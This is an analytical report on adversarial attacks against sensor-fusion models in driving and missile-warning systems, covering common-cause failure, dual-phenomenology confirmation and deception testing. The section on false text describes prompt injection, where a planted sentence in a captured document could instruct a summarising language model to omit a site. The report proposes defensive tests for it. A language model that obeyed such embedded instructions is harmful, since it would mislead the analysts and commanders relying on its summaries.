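In late fusion, an attack on one detector can at most push its score to 0 or 1. When a model fuses features instead, their values are usually unbounded. A small change to an image can produce features unlike any seen in training, which later layers then mix with the good features from the other sensor. In early fusion, misaligned raw data can also cause errors even when each sensor is accurate.

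### RAND's case for fusion

Researchers disagree about whether fusion makes these attacks impractical. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it makes them much harder. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, uses a hypothetical scenario in which US forces use aerial cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable asset that the enemy wants to keep hidden. AI systems examine each source separately, and a fusion system combines the detections.

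Much of the researchers' case concerns how hard it is to fool even one sensor. They designed patterns to confuse image detectors, attached printed copies to a jeep and filmed it from a drone. Patterns added digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. At realistic distances, an enemy might need patterns the size of football fields.

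They calculate that even a pattern that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would reveal the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. A pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next, which is nearly identical, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

In another experiment, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues simulated bright reflections over vehicles in radar images. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 57 to 32, but retraining it on such images raised the score to 56. Retraining helps only after someone has noticed the attack, and the researchers acknowledge that attacks that hide objects are hard to notice.

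RAND offered no experiment to support its case for fusion. It argued that attacks were limited to one type of sensor, so a printed pattern would not fool radar or a communications intercept. The claim that attacks were limited to one type of sensor was already out of date. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Cao and colleagues had fooled a camera and lidar together in 2021 with 3D-printed objects, and a 2024 attack used a single object against camera, lidar and radar. But those sensors all respond to an object's shape or surface, and a printed object does not change an intercepted radio call. RAND's argument is therefore stronger for the mix of sensors it considered than for the sensors on a car.

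RAND also warns against simple majority voting among sensors. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after two of its three sensor types failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her track history each time, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a running model of each object and matches new detections to it whatever their classification.

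An attacker could cause the same failure deliberately. In *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on attacks against autonomous vehicles, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this on recorded driving data by switching an object's label from car to motorcycle. After half a second, the tracker dropped the car's track, and the new track was too short for the software to predict where the object would go.

### Attacks through one sensor

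Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, reach the opposite conclusion from RAND, arguing that a fusion model is only as secure as its most vulnerable sensor. They attacked six models that fuse camera and lidar data by altering only the camera images. Lidar contributes more to the accuracy of these models, but a camera is cheaper to deceive.

The attack succeeded against all six models, but no single pattern worked on all of them. A pattern on the road cut the mAP of two models from 82.4 to 35.3 because they stopped detecting objects near it. Other models were not affected by changes to the road but were sensitive to changes to the objects. A pattern attached to a target cut its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. A tester who used only the road pattern would have passed models that are vulnerable to the pattern on the target.

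Cheng and colleagues choose between the patterns by measuring which parts of an image matter for detection. They search for the smallest set of changes that lowers the model's detection scores. If those changes are on average more than three times as strong on objects as on the background, the model counts as object-sensitive. The search needs a copy of the model because it repeatedly calculates how each change to the image affects the output.

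The RAND and Cheng studies partly concern different systems. RAND's hypothetical system combines separate detections, so a fooled camera model cannot corrupt the radar model's detections. Cheng and colleagues mainly attacked models that combine features, which lack this protection. RAND also assumed that the enemy had to alter the physical world from far away, while a car may pass within metres of an attacker's pattern.

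The other main factor is how much the network depends on the attacked sensor. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that many published attacks work only if one sensor dominates the fused result. This dependence can change from moment to moment. In one attack they describe, Shen and colleagues waited until false satellite positions could override the more reliable sensors, then used them to push a simulated car off the road. Testers should therefore measure dependence both on average and when the other sensors are performing badly.

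### The October 2026 camera-radar study

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* measures how five models perform when one sensor is attacked at a time. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances. The attacker has no access to the models and tries only to reduce their overall accuracy.

Four of the models combine features partway through the network. DORN combines them near the end, which the researchers call late fusion, but it does not combine separate predictions. They found no early-fusion model with public code, so the results apply to models between early and late fusion.

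The researchers attacked the radar data by changing the measured depth of points, adding ghost points, or deleting real ones. The table gives mAP for the two detectors and the increase in average error for the three distance models.

| Radar attack | Strength | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | RC-PDA (error) | Cam&mmWave (error) | DORN (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.0 | 57.5 | – | – | – |
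| Depth error | 50% | 37.7 | 56.9 | +0.6% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Depth error | 100% | 37.3 | 55.1 | +4.8% | +3.2% | +2.1% |
| Depth error | 200% | 36.5 | 53.0 | +20.9% | +13.3% | +16.8% |
| Ghost points added | 10% | 38.6 | 58.2 | +0.3% | +0.2% | +0.2% |
| Ghost points added | 30% | 38.6 | 56.1 | +1.7% | +1.1% | +0.9% |
| Ghost points added | 50% | 37.2 | 53.7 | +2.5% | +1.7% | +1.5% |
| Points deleted | 30% | 37.5 | 57.2 | +0.3% | +0.4% | +0.2% |
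| Points deleted | 50% | 37.1 | 56.6 | +1.4% | +1.1% | +0.8% |
| Points deleted | 70% | 37.0 | 55.9 | +4.1% | +2.7% | +2.2% |

Both detectors kept most of their accuracy under even the strongest radar attacks. Adding 10 per cent ghost points slightly improved both detectors, so accuracy differences of less than one point probably mean little.

The eight camera attacks did far more damage. They were three ordinary blurs, four kinds of motion blur and a lens distortion. The table shows the three attacks that the researchers treat as representative. Clean scores differ from those in the radar tests, so only the changes in score are comparable. RC-PDA has two sets of camera results, and the table uses the one with the lower clean error.

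| Camera attack | Strength | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | RC-PDA (error) | Cam&mmWave (error) | DORN (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.3 | 47.3 | – | – | – |
| Gaussian blur | Mild | 33.6 | 44.2 | +22% | +97% | +28% |
| Gaussian blur | Medium | 27.7 | 36.2 | +72% | +398% | +67% |
| Gaussian blur | Strong | 27.2 | 35.3 | +130% | +417% | +96% |
| Vertical motion blur | Mild | 29.0 | 40.7 | +48% | +251% | +104% |
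| Vertical motion blur | Medium | 27.2 | 36.1 | +111% | +392% | +247% |
| Vertical motion blur | Strong | 27.2 | 35.4 | +175% | +412% | +333% |
| Lens distortion | Mild | 31.1 | 43.4 | +32% | +88% | +33% |
| Lens distortion | Medium | 27.6 | 39.0 | +77% | +220% | +58% |
| Lens distortion | Strong | 27.0 | 36.6 | +111% | +280% | +76% |

The mildest vertical blur raised distance error by 251 per cent for Cam&mmWave, 48 per cent for RC-PDA and 104 per cent for DORN. The researchers highlight the Cam&mmWave figure.

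Under strong camera attacks, both detectors' scores level off at about three-quarters of their clean values. The recordings come from cars with six cameras, and the researchers altered only the front camera's images. If the scores cover all six views, as is usual with these recordings, the detectors may have lost nearly all their accuracy in the front view while the other five views kept the average up. Testers should score the attacked part of the scene separately.

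The imbalance arises because the models rely on the camera, and that reliance is partly built in. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, the detectors commonly identify possible objects in the images first and then keep only the radar points that match them, so they discard most ghosts. A model that works this way resists radar attacks largely because it makes little use of the radar, and it would also discard a radar return from a real missile hidden by cloud.

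The researchers propose, but have not tested, a defence in which future models measure disagreement between the sensors and give less weight to whichever seems unreliable. For distance, they suggest dividing the difference between the two estimates by the sum of their stated errors. If a camera puts a car at 40 metres with an error of 4, and radar puts it at 60 metres with an error of 1, the result is 20/5 = 4, a clear conflict. This ratio doesn't show which sensor is wrong. A prediction from earlier data may help, unless the attacker has been shifting the track slowly.

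### What the surveys found

Zhang, Luo and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only four of which had been tested against a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their survey of 48 studies. Forty-one attacked the data entering a sensor or its model, and only six attacked the fusion stage, though the categories overlap. Sixteen studies proposed fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack.

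Most of the 48 studies used simulations or existing recordings, and fewer included physical tests. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that test systems are often simpler than real ones. Baidu's Apollo driving software, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting its motion and may make no prediction for a slow object. An attack that works on a prediction model alone may therefore fail against the full system. Likewise, an attack that works on a fusion network alone may fail when a tracker processes the network's output.

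There is little direct evidence for either side of the dispute. Some fused models failed in tests where an attacker controlled one sensor, but too few tests include fusion to show how common such failures are.

### Certified robustness

A test covers only the attacks that someone has tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit can change the system's answer.

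*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence for models with several types of input. The system takes a small random sample of each input, runs the network on those samples, and repeats this 100 times, then uses the most common answer. If an attacker has changed only a few elements of the input, many of the samples contain none of the changed elements and give the same answer as before the attack.

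In one experiment, the network identified emotions from 108 video frames and 79,380 audio elements. Each sample contained 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the audio elements. If an attacker changes eight of each, about 61 per cent of samples contain no changed element. Call that share o. In the worst case, the attacker moves all the other samples from the leading answer to the runner-up. Leaving out small rounding terms, the answer is safe if

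p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2(1 − o)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of samples that give the leading answer and the runner-up. Here the lead must be at least 78 percentage points. The system guaranteed correct answers for more than 40 per cent of the test clips, while an older method designed for a single input guaranteed none.

With ten changed elements of each kind, the required lead rises to 93 points and the guarantee falls to zero, because even 100 unanimous samples are not enough to prove a lead that large at the confidence level the researchers chose. A guarantee of zero doesn't mean an attack would succeed on every clip, and taking more samples might restore some of the guarantee.

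The guarantee holds only if the attacker changes a limited number of elements, though each can change by any amount. This suits damage to a small part of an image but not a spoofed feed, in which the attacker may control every element. Small targets are also a problem because the samples can miss them. In a second experiment, which identified roads, each sample kept about 2 per cent of the camera pixels. At that rate, a sample would include at least one pixel of a ten-pixel missile plume only 18 per cent of the time, so most samples would show no missile.

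In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) certify robustness to rotation of the car ahead within a set range of angles, or to a change in its distance. They add random noise to the camera and lidar data, take the median of the outputs, and check a fine grid of angles or distances. They then extend the result to the whole range by bounding how much the data can change between grid points. The bound relies on an assumption that they checked in experiments but did not prove.

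In simulated driving, the best result for rotation guaranteed detection in every case, about 25 percentage points better than single-sensor models. But the guarantee assumes that both sensors observe the same real car in the same position, so it does not cover an attacker who feeds them different scenes. For a warning system, a similar guarantee could cover variation in a missile's angle or distance, but not a false track.

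### From cars to military sensors

Khan and colleagues limited their survey to road vehicles because drones and other robots use different sensors and software. Warning systems differ from road vehicles even more. Nearby objects fill many pixels in a car's camera image, while a distant missile may fill only a few. A printed pattern is useless at that range, which supports RAND's view of physical attacks. But with so few pixels, the network also has little other data to compare against, so a small change to the data can matter more.

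The number of targets differs too. Driving tests score a model on scenes full of cars and pedestrians. A warning system goes years without an attack and might then have to track hundreds of missiles at once. A drop in mAP on a busy street does not predict how often a model will report a missile in an empty sky, or whether it will lose one in a large attack. RAND leaves out false objects, so its reassuring findings do not apply to false warnings.

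Researchers attack public models and data, whereas military ones are secret. RAND's evidence suggests that secrecy helps less than one might expect. In a small experiment with everyday photographs, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues cut a classifier's accuracy from 73 to 8 per cent when they had full knowledge of it, and to 18 per cent when they had no access to its data or design. They caution that the photographs may have been uniform enough to make a good substitute model easy to build. An opponent without recordings from American infrared satellites would probably find it harder to build one.

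A state has more money and time than a university team, and may have a spy or a way into the network. RAND excluded attacks delivered through the network, which would avoid the problem of distance. But Cheng and colleagues could try thousands of small changes on the actual model and see the result of each, while a state attacking a warning system may have one chance and no feedback.

The percentages from driving studies therefore shouldn't be applied to warning systems, but fusion models in those systems are likely to fail in the same ways. Any network that combines features can pass corrupted data from one sensor into the fused result, and can learn to depend too heavily on one sensor. Testers can measure both failures by repeating the camera-radar experiment on recorded infrared and radar data, attacking each feed at several strengths and including a clean run for comparison.

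### False text and language models

The Defense Innovation Unit wants a space-threat tool that combines sensor data with intelligence reports. If a language model summarises the reports, an opponent can try to influence the summary through text. The driving studies do not help assess this risk because their models do not read text.

A language model receives its instructions and the documents it must summarise as one stream of text. A sentence in a captured document can therefore act as an instruction, for example to omit any mention of a certain site. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An opponent can also plant a false report that contains no instruction. A model that summarises the report accurately will repeat the falsehood, perhaps without the original's warning that the source was unconfirmed. If several reports repeat one source, the summary may present them as independent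 confirmation, much as a fusion centre can count one measurement twice.

False text can also come from an AI system earlier in the chain. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues altered a recording of the phrase "we plan on retreating" so that speech-recognition software transcribed it as "continue forward". The altered recording sounded the same to a listener, but anyone who read only the transcript, or a summary of it, would have had no reason to doubt it. The attack was not yet practical because it required full knowledge of the software and failed when they played the recording aloud and sent it by radio.

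An opponent can use false text to change how people or software interpret a real but ambiguous detection, without tampering with any sensor. Suppose an infrared signal is ten times as likely after a launch as without one. If the estimated chance of a launch was 0.1 per cent beforehand, the signal raises it to about 1 per cent. If a false report has already raised the estimate to 5 per cent, the same signal raises it to about 34 per cent.

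Testers can add labelled false passages to archived reports and run the summariser with and without them on the same sensor data. Some passages should contain instructions and others only false claims. Testers should score whether the model followed an instruction, repeated a false claim as fact, named the source, and kept any stated doubt. They also need to check whether the threat assessment changed, since one false sentence in a long summary may matter little if nobody acts on it.

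## Confirmation by independent sensors

In missile warning, the rule of dual phenomenology guards against a fault or deception that affects one sensor. It requires a second sensor that works on a different physical principle to detect the attack too. The rule works only if the two sensors fail for different reasons, so testers need to examine what the sensors share as well as how each performs.

### What the rule requires

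An infrared satellite can follow a missile only for the few minutes its engine burns. A ground radar can detect the missile whether or not the engine is running, but only once the missile rises above the radar's horizon. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a plume to the satellite, but it produces no radar echo. On radar, an object in orbit can look like a missile even though it has no plume.

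The 2011 Strategic Command instruction defines warning coverage as the ability to detect launches by both infrared and radar. Hayes lists the time needed to obtain this dual phenomenology among the criteria behind the instruction's redacted performance measures. Until radar detects the missile, the warning depends on infrared alone.

Sources differ on what the American rule prevents. Saltini and colleagues write that the system triggers an alert only after two different and independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, describe the rule as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. The instruction lets a single sensor system or its operator send a notification. These accounts are compatible if one sensor can prompt a first report but two must agree before the warning counts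 as confirmed. A tester should find out which step the rule blocks, and whether software or only procedure enforces it.

Two infrared satellites do not satisfy the rule. Their different viewing angles help to reject glints, which usually appear from only one direction. But Hayes notes that warning sensors can also pick up an aircraft's afterburner. An afterburner gives off heat in every direction, so both satellites could detect it and raise the same false alarm.

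Even when both sensors correctly detect a rocket, their agreement does not show that it is part of an attack, because it may be on a test flight. The sensors also cannot identify its warhead, and War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* points out that only the end of a missile's flight shows unambiguously whether the strike is nuclear.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose two sensors each have a one in a thousand chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour. If the false alarms are independent, the chance that both sensors raise one in the same hour is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which works out to an average of one joint false alarm every 114 years.

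Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects both. If p is each sensor's false-alarm probability and β is the shared fraction, the joint probability is

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is 0.00001 and the second is 0.00000098, so the total is about eleven in a million. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. They use the term "common-cause failure" for one fault that disables several supposedly independent channels.

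| Share of alarms with a common cause | Joint false alarms per million hours | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 114 years |
| 0.1% | 2 | 57 years |
| 1% | 11 | 10 years |
| 10% | 101 | 14 months |

Shared causes of false alarms limit the benefit of better sensors. If 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms have a shared cause, cutting each sensor's false-alarm rate tenfold reduces the joint rate only elevenfold, compared with a hundredfold for fully independent sensors. Adding a third sensor exposed to the same cause reduces the joint rate by just 9 per cent.

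The model's test of agreement is also loose, because it counts any two alarms in the same hour. In practice, the radar's detection has to match the path predicted from the infrared data. If only one independent coincidence in a hundred matches, the rate of joint false alarms without a shared cause falls to one in a hundred million. A shared cause, such as a simulated attack that leaks into both feeds, may produce a perfect match every time, which would make joint false alarms about a thousand times more frequent.

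The shared fraction also affects how strongly two matching alarms indicate an attack. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in 10,000, and that both sensors would certainly detect one. If the sensors are independent and both raise an alarm, the probability of an attack rises to 99 per cent. If 10 per cent of their false alarms share a cause, it rises only to 50 per cent, although operators would see the same two alarms.

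All these figures are invented, and nobody outside the warning system can give a public value for β. Past records would not give the right value for an attack, because an opponent who gains control of something both channels use can deliberately cause two matching alarms.

### Where two channels meet

Sensors with nothing in common physically can still share much of what lies between the antenna and the commander.

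| Shared element | How it can defeat both channels | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A defect in a shared module misreads both sensors' data | Plant a known defect in a copy of the module |
| Clocks | A wrong time makes unrelated detections look simultaneous | Shift the common time in recorded logs |
| Links | One relay or message processor drops or alters both feeds | Corrupt both feeds at that point |
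| Training data | Two classifiers learned from the same launches and both misjudge a new rocket | Leave one type of launch out of both training sets |
| Displays | One program draws old or simulated tracks as current detections from both sensors | Replay an exercise through a copy of the display |
| Operators' expectations | An analyst who has seen the infrared alarm reads a faint echo as a missile | Show the same echo with and without the alarm |

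The American system has some of these shared elements. The instruction describes a communications processor that handles incoming sensor reports and sends out the correlated results, so a fault there could affect reports from more than one type of sensor. In 1979 and 1980, officers were able to recognise false warnings because they could check the radars and satellites directly.

Modernisation may make the radars less reliable as checks on one another. In May 2026 the Space Force announced a single programme to replace hardware and software in eight radars, including five that provide early warning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World*. If the radars receive common software, one defect could affect them all, though not the infrared satellites unless they used the same code. The first phase covers at most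 four radars, and the others follow from fiscal 2030, so testers should have a few years to compare old and new designs on the same objects.

The sensors are also connected when the system uses an infrared track to point the radar. This cueing saves time, but if the radar also accepts weaker echoes in that area, a false infrared track makes a false radar detection more likely. The sensors' errors are then no longer independent, even though the sensors work on different principles.

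### What a fused score can hide

Computers have combined warning data for decades. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, describes rule-based systems that identify a missile's launch and path and pass the result to human operators for validation. These systems apply rules that developers wrote, so an operator or investigator can trace each step. But a learned fusion model may produce one score without showing how much each sensor contributed.

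In the following invented example, the odds of an attack start at one to a thousand. Each sensor's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an attack than if there is none. A ratio of 1 means no evidence either way. The fused odds are the starting odds multiplied by both sensors' ratios.

| Situation | Infrared ratio | Radar ratio | Fused probability |
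|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors support an attack | 100 | 100 | 91% |
| Radar has no coverage | 10,000 | 1 | 91% |
| Radar should see the missile but doesn't | 100,000 | 1/10 | 91% |

Only the first case has support from two physical principles. In the last case, the radar data count against an attack, but very strong infrared evidence outweighs them. An attacker can therefore produce a confident fused warning by raising one sensor's score far enough, much as attacks through one sensor defeated some of the driving models.

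Under time pressure, an operator may not check the evidence behind the score. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people rely more on technology when stakes are high and time is short, and he doubts they would have time to verify an AI system's conclusions independently. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. These arguments draw on automation in other fields, so they give testers a reason to measure the effect on warning crews but don't establish its size.

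### China's early warning

Richter and Tom apply this argument to China in their April 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. China has built large radars and infrared satellites, which the Pentagon believes would let it launch a counterstrike before an opponent's first weapons explode. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom judge that it probably lacks the rule requiring both types of sensor to confirm an attack.

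China's 2015 defence white paper gave priority to early warning and rapid response, and a 2020 military textbook called for land-based missiles on high alert while hardly mentioning false alarms. A 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that Chinese writers worried mainly about missed detections, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. More recently, a director at a Rocket Force research academy was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

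Researchers linked to China's Korla missile test complex have tried to make missile detection faster and more automatic by combining data from several sensors. Other military-affiliated studies use AI models to fuse sensor data into a single identification. Chinese research on false alarms also mostly proposes technical remedies, such as combining several scans within a tracker's gate or suppressing false sources in infrared satellite data. Richter and Tom infer that the military would rather improve the software than add a rule that adds delay.

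Richter and Tom think automated retaliation is unlikely, and they also report evidence for that view. A writer in the Chinese military's newspaper cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation, and a retired senior colonel warned that higher readiness would make false alarms more likely. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

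They acknowledge that secrecy rules out high confidence and that fusion is compatible with dual phenomenology. Three signs would count against their conclusion:

- evidence that fused results only advise operators and are not the basis for nuclear use
- separate assessments for each type of sensor, which they call "dual algorithms"
- more discussion by political leaders of false alarms in strategic warning

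They found few of these signs in Chinese military journals and discussions, but that is weak evidence that the safeguard doesn't exist. A confirmation rule would probably be secret, and the American instruction stayed out of public view for seven years. Research papers also show what engineers are studying, and American agencies are pursuing fusion too. The analysis makes a better case that fusion could erode the safeguard than that it has done so in China.

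Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so any country's infrared satellites may be unable to confirm what a radar detects. A confirmation rule written for ballistic missiles may therefore be useless when the reported threat is a stealth bomber. Richter and Tom think China wants to track cruise missiles and bombers mainly for air and missile defence.

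### The case for fusion

Richter and Tom concede that fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor, keeps working if a sensor fails, and speeds up detection. In the first row of the table above, the probability of an attack is only 9 per cent based on either sensor alone, but 91 per cent based on both. A system that required a 90 per cent probability from each sensor alone would miss this attack.

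AI may also remove some false alarms before they reach an operator. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi adds that AI could recognise unusual readings from a faulty sensor, which would be valuable because technical failures caused several past false alarms.

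Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could assess an attack faster by combining infrared and radar data with records of earlier launches. He considers the added risk of a false alarm "likely modest" compared with the risk in today's semi-automated system.

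Comparing the new system with the existing one is the right approach, but Long gives no figures, and the total number of false alarms isn't enough to judge which is better. Suppose a new system cuts each sensor's false alarms by 70 per cent but raises the shared fraction from 1 to 10 per cent. Joint false alarms then rise from 11 to 30 per million hours. Operators would have fewer alarms to deal with, but nearly three times as many false alarms would appear to be confirmed.

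Long also suggests adding intelligence on an opponent's nuclear readiness. This could improve the estimate. But like the intelligence reports discussed earlier, it would let weaker sensor evidence cross the alert threshold, especially in a crisis. The readiness data should therefore not count as one of the two confirming sources.

According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI that extended decision time could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop feared that faster analysis might instead encourage faster decisions. Software can process data faster, but the radar still cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. If a fused system confirms an attack minutes earlier than before, testers should check whether it did so without the radar's data.

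### Keeping separate verdicts

A system can produce a fused track and still preserve dual phenomenology if it also calculates one verdict from infrared data alone and another from radar data alone. The fused track helps operators find and follow weak objects, but confirmation also depends on the separate verdicts.

If each sensor has to be convincing by itself, the system loses much of the benefit of fusion. A better rule might require a fused probability of at least 90 per cent and a likelihood ratio of at least 10 from each sensor. In the example, only the case with support from both sensors would pass. Testers would have to establish how reliable the ratios are before setting the exact thresholds.

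The separate verdicts must also come from separate processing. If a network mixes infrared and radar features before producing two scores, both scores may contain information from both sensors. Designers have to calculate each verdict from one sensor's features before mixing them, and keep the fused track out of both calculations. They can still use the fused track to point the radar, provided that they apply the same standard of evidence to the radar's verdict wherever the radar points.

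The display should show whether each type of sensor detected the object, searched and found nothing, or could not search. A coverage rating for a whole threat area doesn't show whether a sensor that did not detect a particular missile was able to search for it.

DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the Pentagon's request for a fused picture of space and missile threats, covers some of what this design needs. Vendors must supply transparent reasoning and data provenance, and document their models and training data. Testers could use that documentation to find training examples the models share. But a list of sources beside a fused score is less useful than separate verdicts, because the list doesn't show whether each source supported the conclusion.

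If the system cannot confirm an attack without radar, an opponent can prevent confirmation by disabling the radars. But if it drops that requirement whenever radar is unavailable, an opponent or an ordinary outage can remove the safeguard against false infrared alarms. A sensible compromise is to keep tracking and label the warning as unconfirmed, so that national leaders can decide how much weight to give it. Testers should simulate both a real attack and a false infrared alarm after the radars fail.

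### Testing for independence

The simplest test is to attack one channel and check whether the other's output changes. Testers take a recording with no missile, add a false launch to the infrared data alone, and compare the radar-only output with that from a clean run. The two should be identical, and even one difference proves that the channels are connected. Testers then reverse the sensors' roles, and repeat both runs with a real missile that they have hidden from one sensor.

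Testers need a simulator that generates new radar data after each cue, because a recording cannot show how a radar would have changed its search in response to a false launch. They can then compare false radar detections with cueing on and off.

Testers can look for shared causes that nobody has listed by running both channels on many recordings that contain no missiles. Suppose each channel raises false alarms in 50 of 10,000 recordings. If the channels were independent, both would raise a false alarm in the same recording about 0.25 times on average, so six such recordings would strongly suggest a common cause. Testers would then look for what the six have in common, such as a software version, a relay or a solar storm. They should also inject the faults listed in the earlier table at the point where the channels meet, because rare shared faults may never appear in the recordings.

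Operators need a similar test. One group judges an ambiguous radar recording alone, and another judges it after seeing an infrared alarm. If 5 of 50 people in the first group call the echo a missile and 20 of 50 in the second do, the alarm has influenced the radar verdict. An alarm can reasonably change someone's overall estimate, but if it also changes the radar verdict, the system counts the infrared evidence twice.

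In the last test, operators trace an alert to its sources. Testers present cases with the same fused score, such as the three in the table, and ask which sensors support the warning, which contradict it, and which have sent no data. They record accuracy and time, with and without the separate verdicts on screen. Some alerts should be false, because otherwise a crew that always trusts the score will appear to do well. This follows advice from the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable to test people and AI together under realistic conditions.

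Tracing information to its source can matter even when no sensor has failed. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Just before the operation, officials checked the report and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo, according to nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN story. Those officials had time to check, but a missile warning crew might have only a few minutes, so a correct trace that takes half an hour should count as a failure.

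Sensor channels can also lose their independence after a system has passed testing. A software update may add a shared module, or developers may retrain two classifiers on the same new data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for periodic independent reviews of nuclear and related systems that take account of AI. For a warning system, such a review should include an updated list of everything the infrared and radar channels share, and testers should repeat the one-channel attack after every change to either channel.

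## Testing against an opponent who deceives and adapts

Most of the tests described so far inject a fault that stays the same throughout a run. A human opponent chooses a false story, tries to make several sensors support it, decides when to present it, and changes method once the defenders detect the deception. It would be a coincidence if clutter appeared on radar and infrared together, or just as a satellite link failed, but an opponent can try to arrange either.

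Deception also limits how much a detection can prove. Suppose a real missile always produces a certain radar signature, and clutter produces it once in a thousand cases. Seeing the signature then multiplies the odds of a missile by 1,000. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that the opponent is presenting a decoy with the same signature, the multiplier falls to about 20. Even a radar that never confused clutter with missiles could not raise it above 20.

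### The main forms of deception

| Form | What the opponent does | What a tester adds to the data | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Presents objects that resemble real targets | Labelled false objects that match across several feeds | Decoys accepted as real, and real objects dismissed as decoys |
| Camouflage | Makes a real target resemble something harmless | A real object with a weakened or altered signature | Time taken to detect and identify it |
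| Feints | Stages real activity in one place to draw attention from another | A convincing minor event just before the main one | Delay in noticing the main event |
| False routine | Repeats suspicious activity until it looks normal | Weeks of slowly rising activity before an attack | Whether the system still raises an alert |
| Floods | Presents more targets than the software or crew can examine | Objects in steadily increasing numbers | Share of real targets examined in time |

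Feints are hard to catch with the defences in earlier sections, because every detection in a feint is accurate. Motion checks, message authentication and a second type of sensor will all confirm the detections.

The best-known decoy case is from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, where Serbian forces built dummy guns from logs and truck wheels and a dummy bridge from plastic sheeting. John Barry and Evan Thomas reported in *Newsweek* in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks, compared with an early claim of 120, and evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had listed as confirmed. NATO also used imagery and other intelligence to reach its official figure of 93 tanks, and defenders of that figure pointed out that the Serbs had removed wrecks. Decoys explain only part of the gap, and nobody has established how much of it.

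Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine built the decoys, so its count may be biased. Russia's count was no more reliable, since an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to destroy more launchers than the United States had sent. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that Russia was using decoys too, mixing many unarmed drones with armed ones to use up Ukrainian air defences.

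Both wars show that a deceived force cannot reliably score its own performance. A tester who labels every decoy in advance avoids that problem but has to make sure the decoys are as convincing as an opponent's.

Suppose a crew has time to examine 20 tracks in an attack with 10 real missiles and 90 decoys. A classifier flags 9 of the missiles and 18 of the decoys. If the crew picks 20 of these 27 tracks at random, it examines between six and seven real missiles on average. If the attacker uses 290 decoys instead, the same classifier flags 58 of them, and the crew examines fewer than three real missiles on average. The classifier still flags the same share of missiles and the same share of decoys, so a test with one fixed number of decoys would not reveal this drop.

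An opponent can use false routine to exploit software that learns what normal activity looks like. In *Operations in deception* (2020), an essay for the Australian defence website The Forge, Jacob Simpson warns that an opponent could keep activity below the alert threshold or gradually teach the software to accept abnormal behaviour. Suppose software raises an alert when daily flights exceed a baseline by more than 50 per cent, and moves the baseline a tenth of the way towards each day's count. A jump from 20 flights to 40 triggers an alert at once. If flights instead grow by 3 per cent a day, they reach 118 a day after 60 days without ever exceeding the baseline by more than 30 per cent. A second, fixed baseline would have triggered an alert on day 14. It would also raise false alerts whenever traffic grew for innocent reasons, so testers need recordings of both innocent and deceptive growth.

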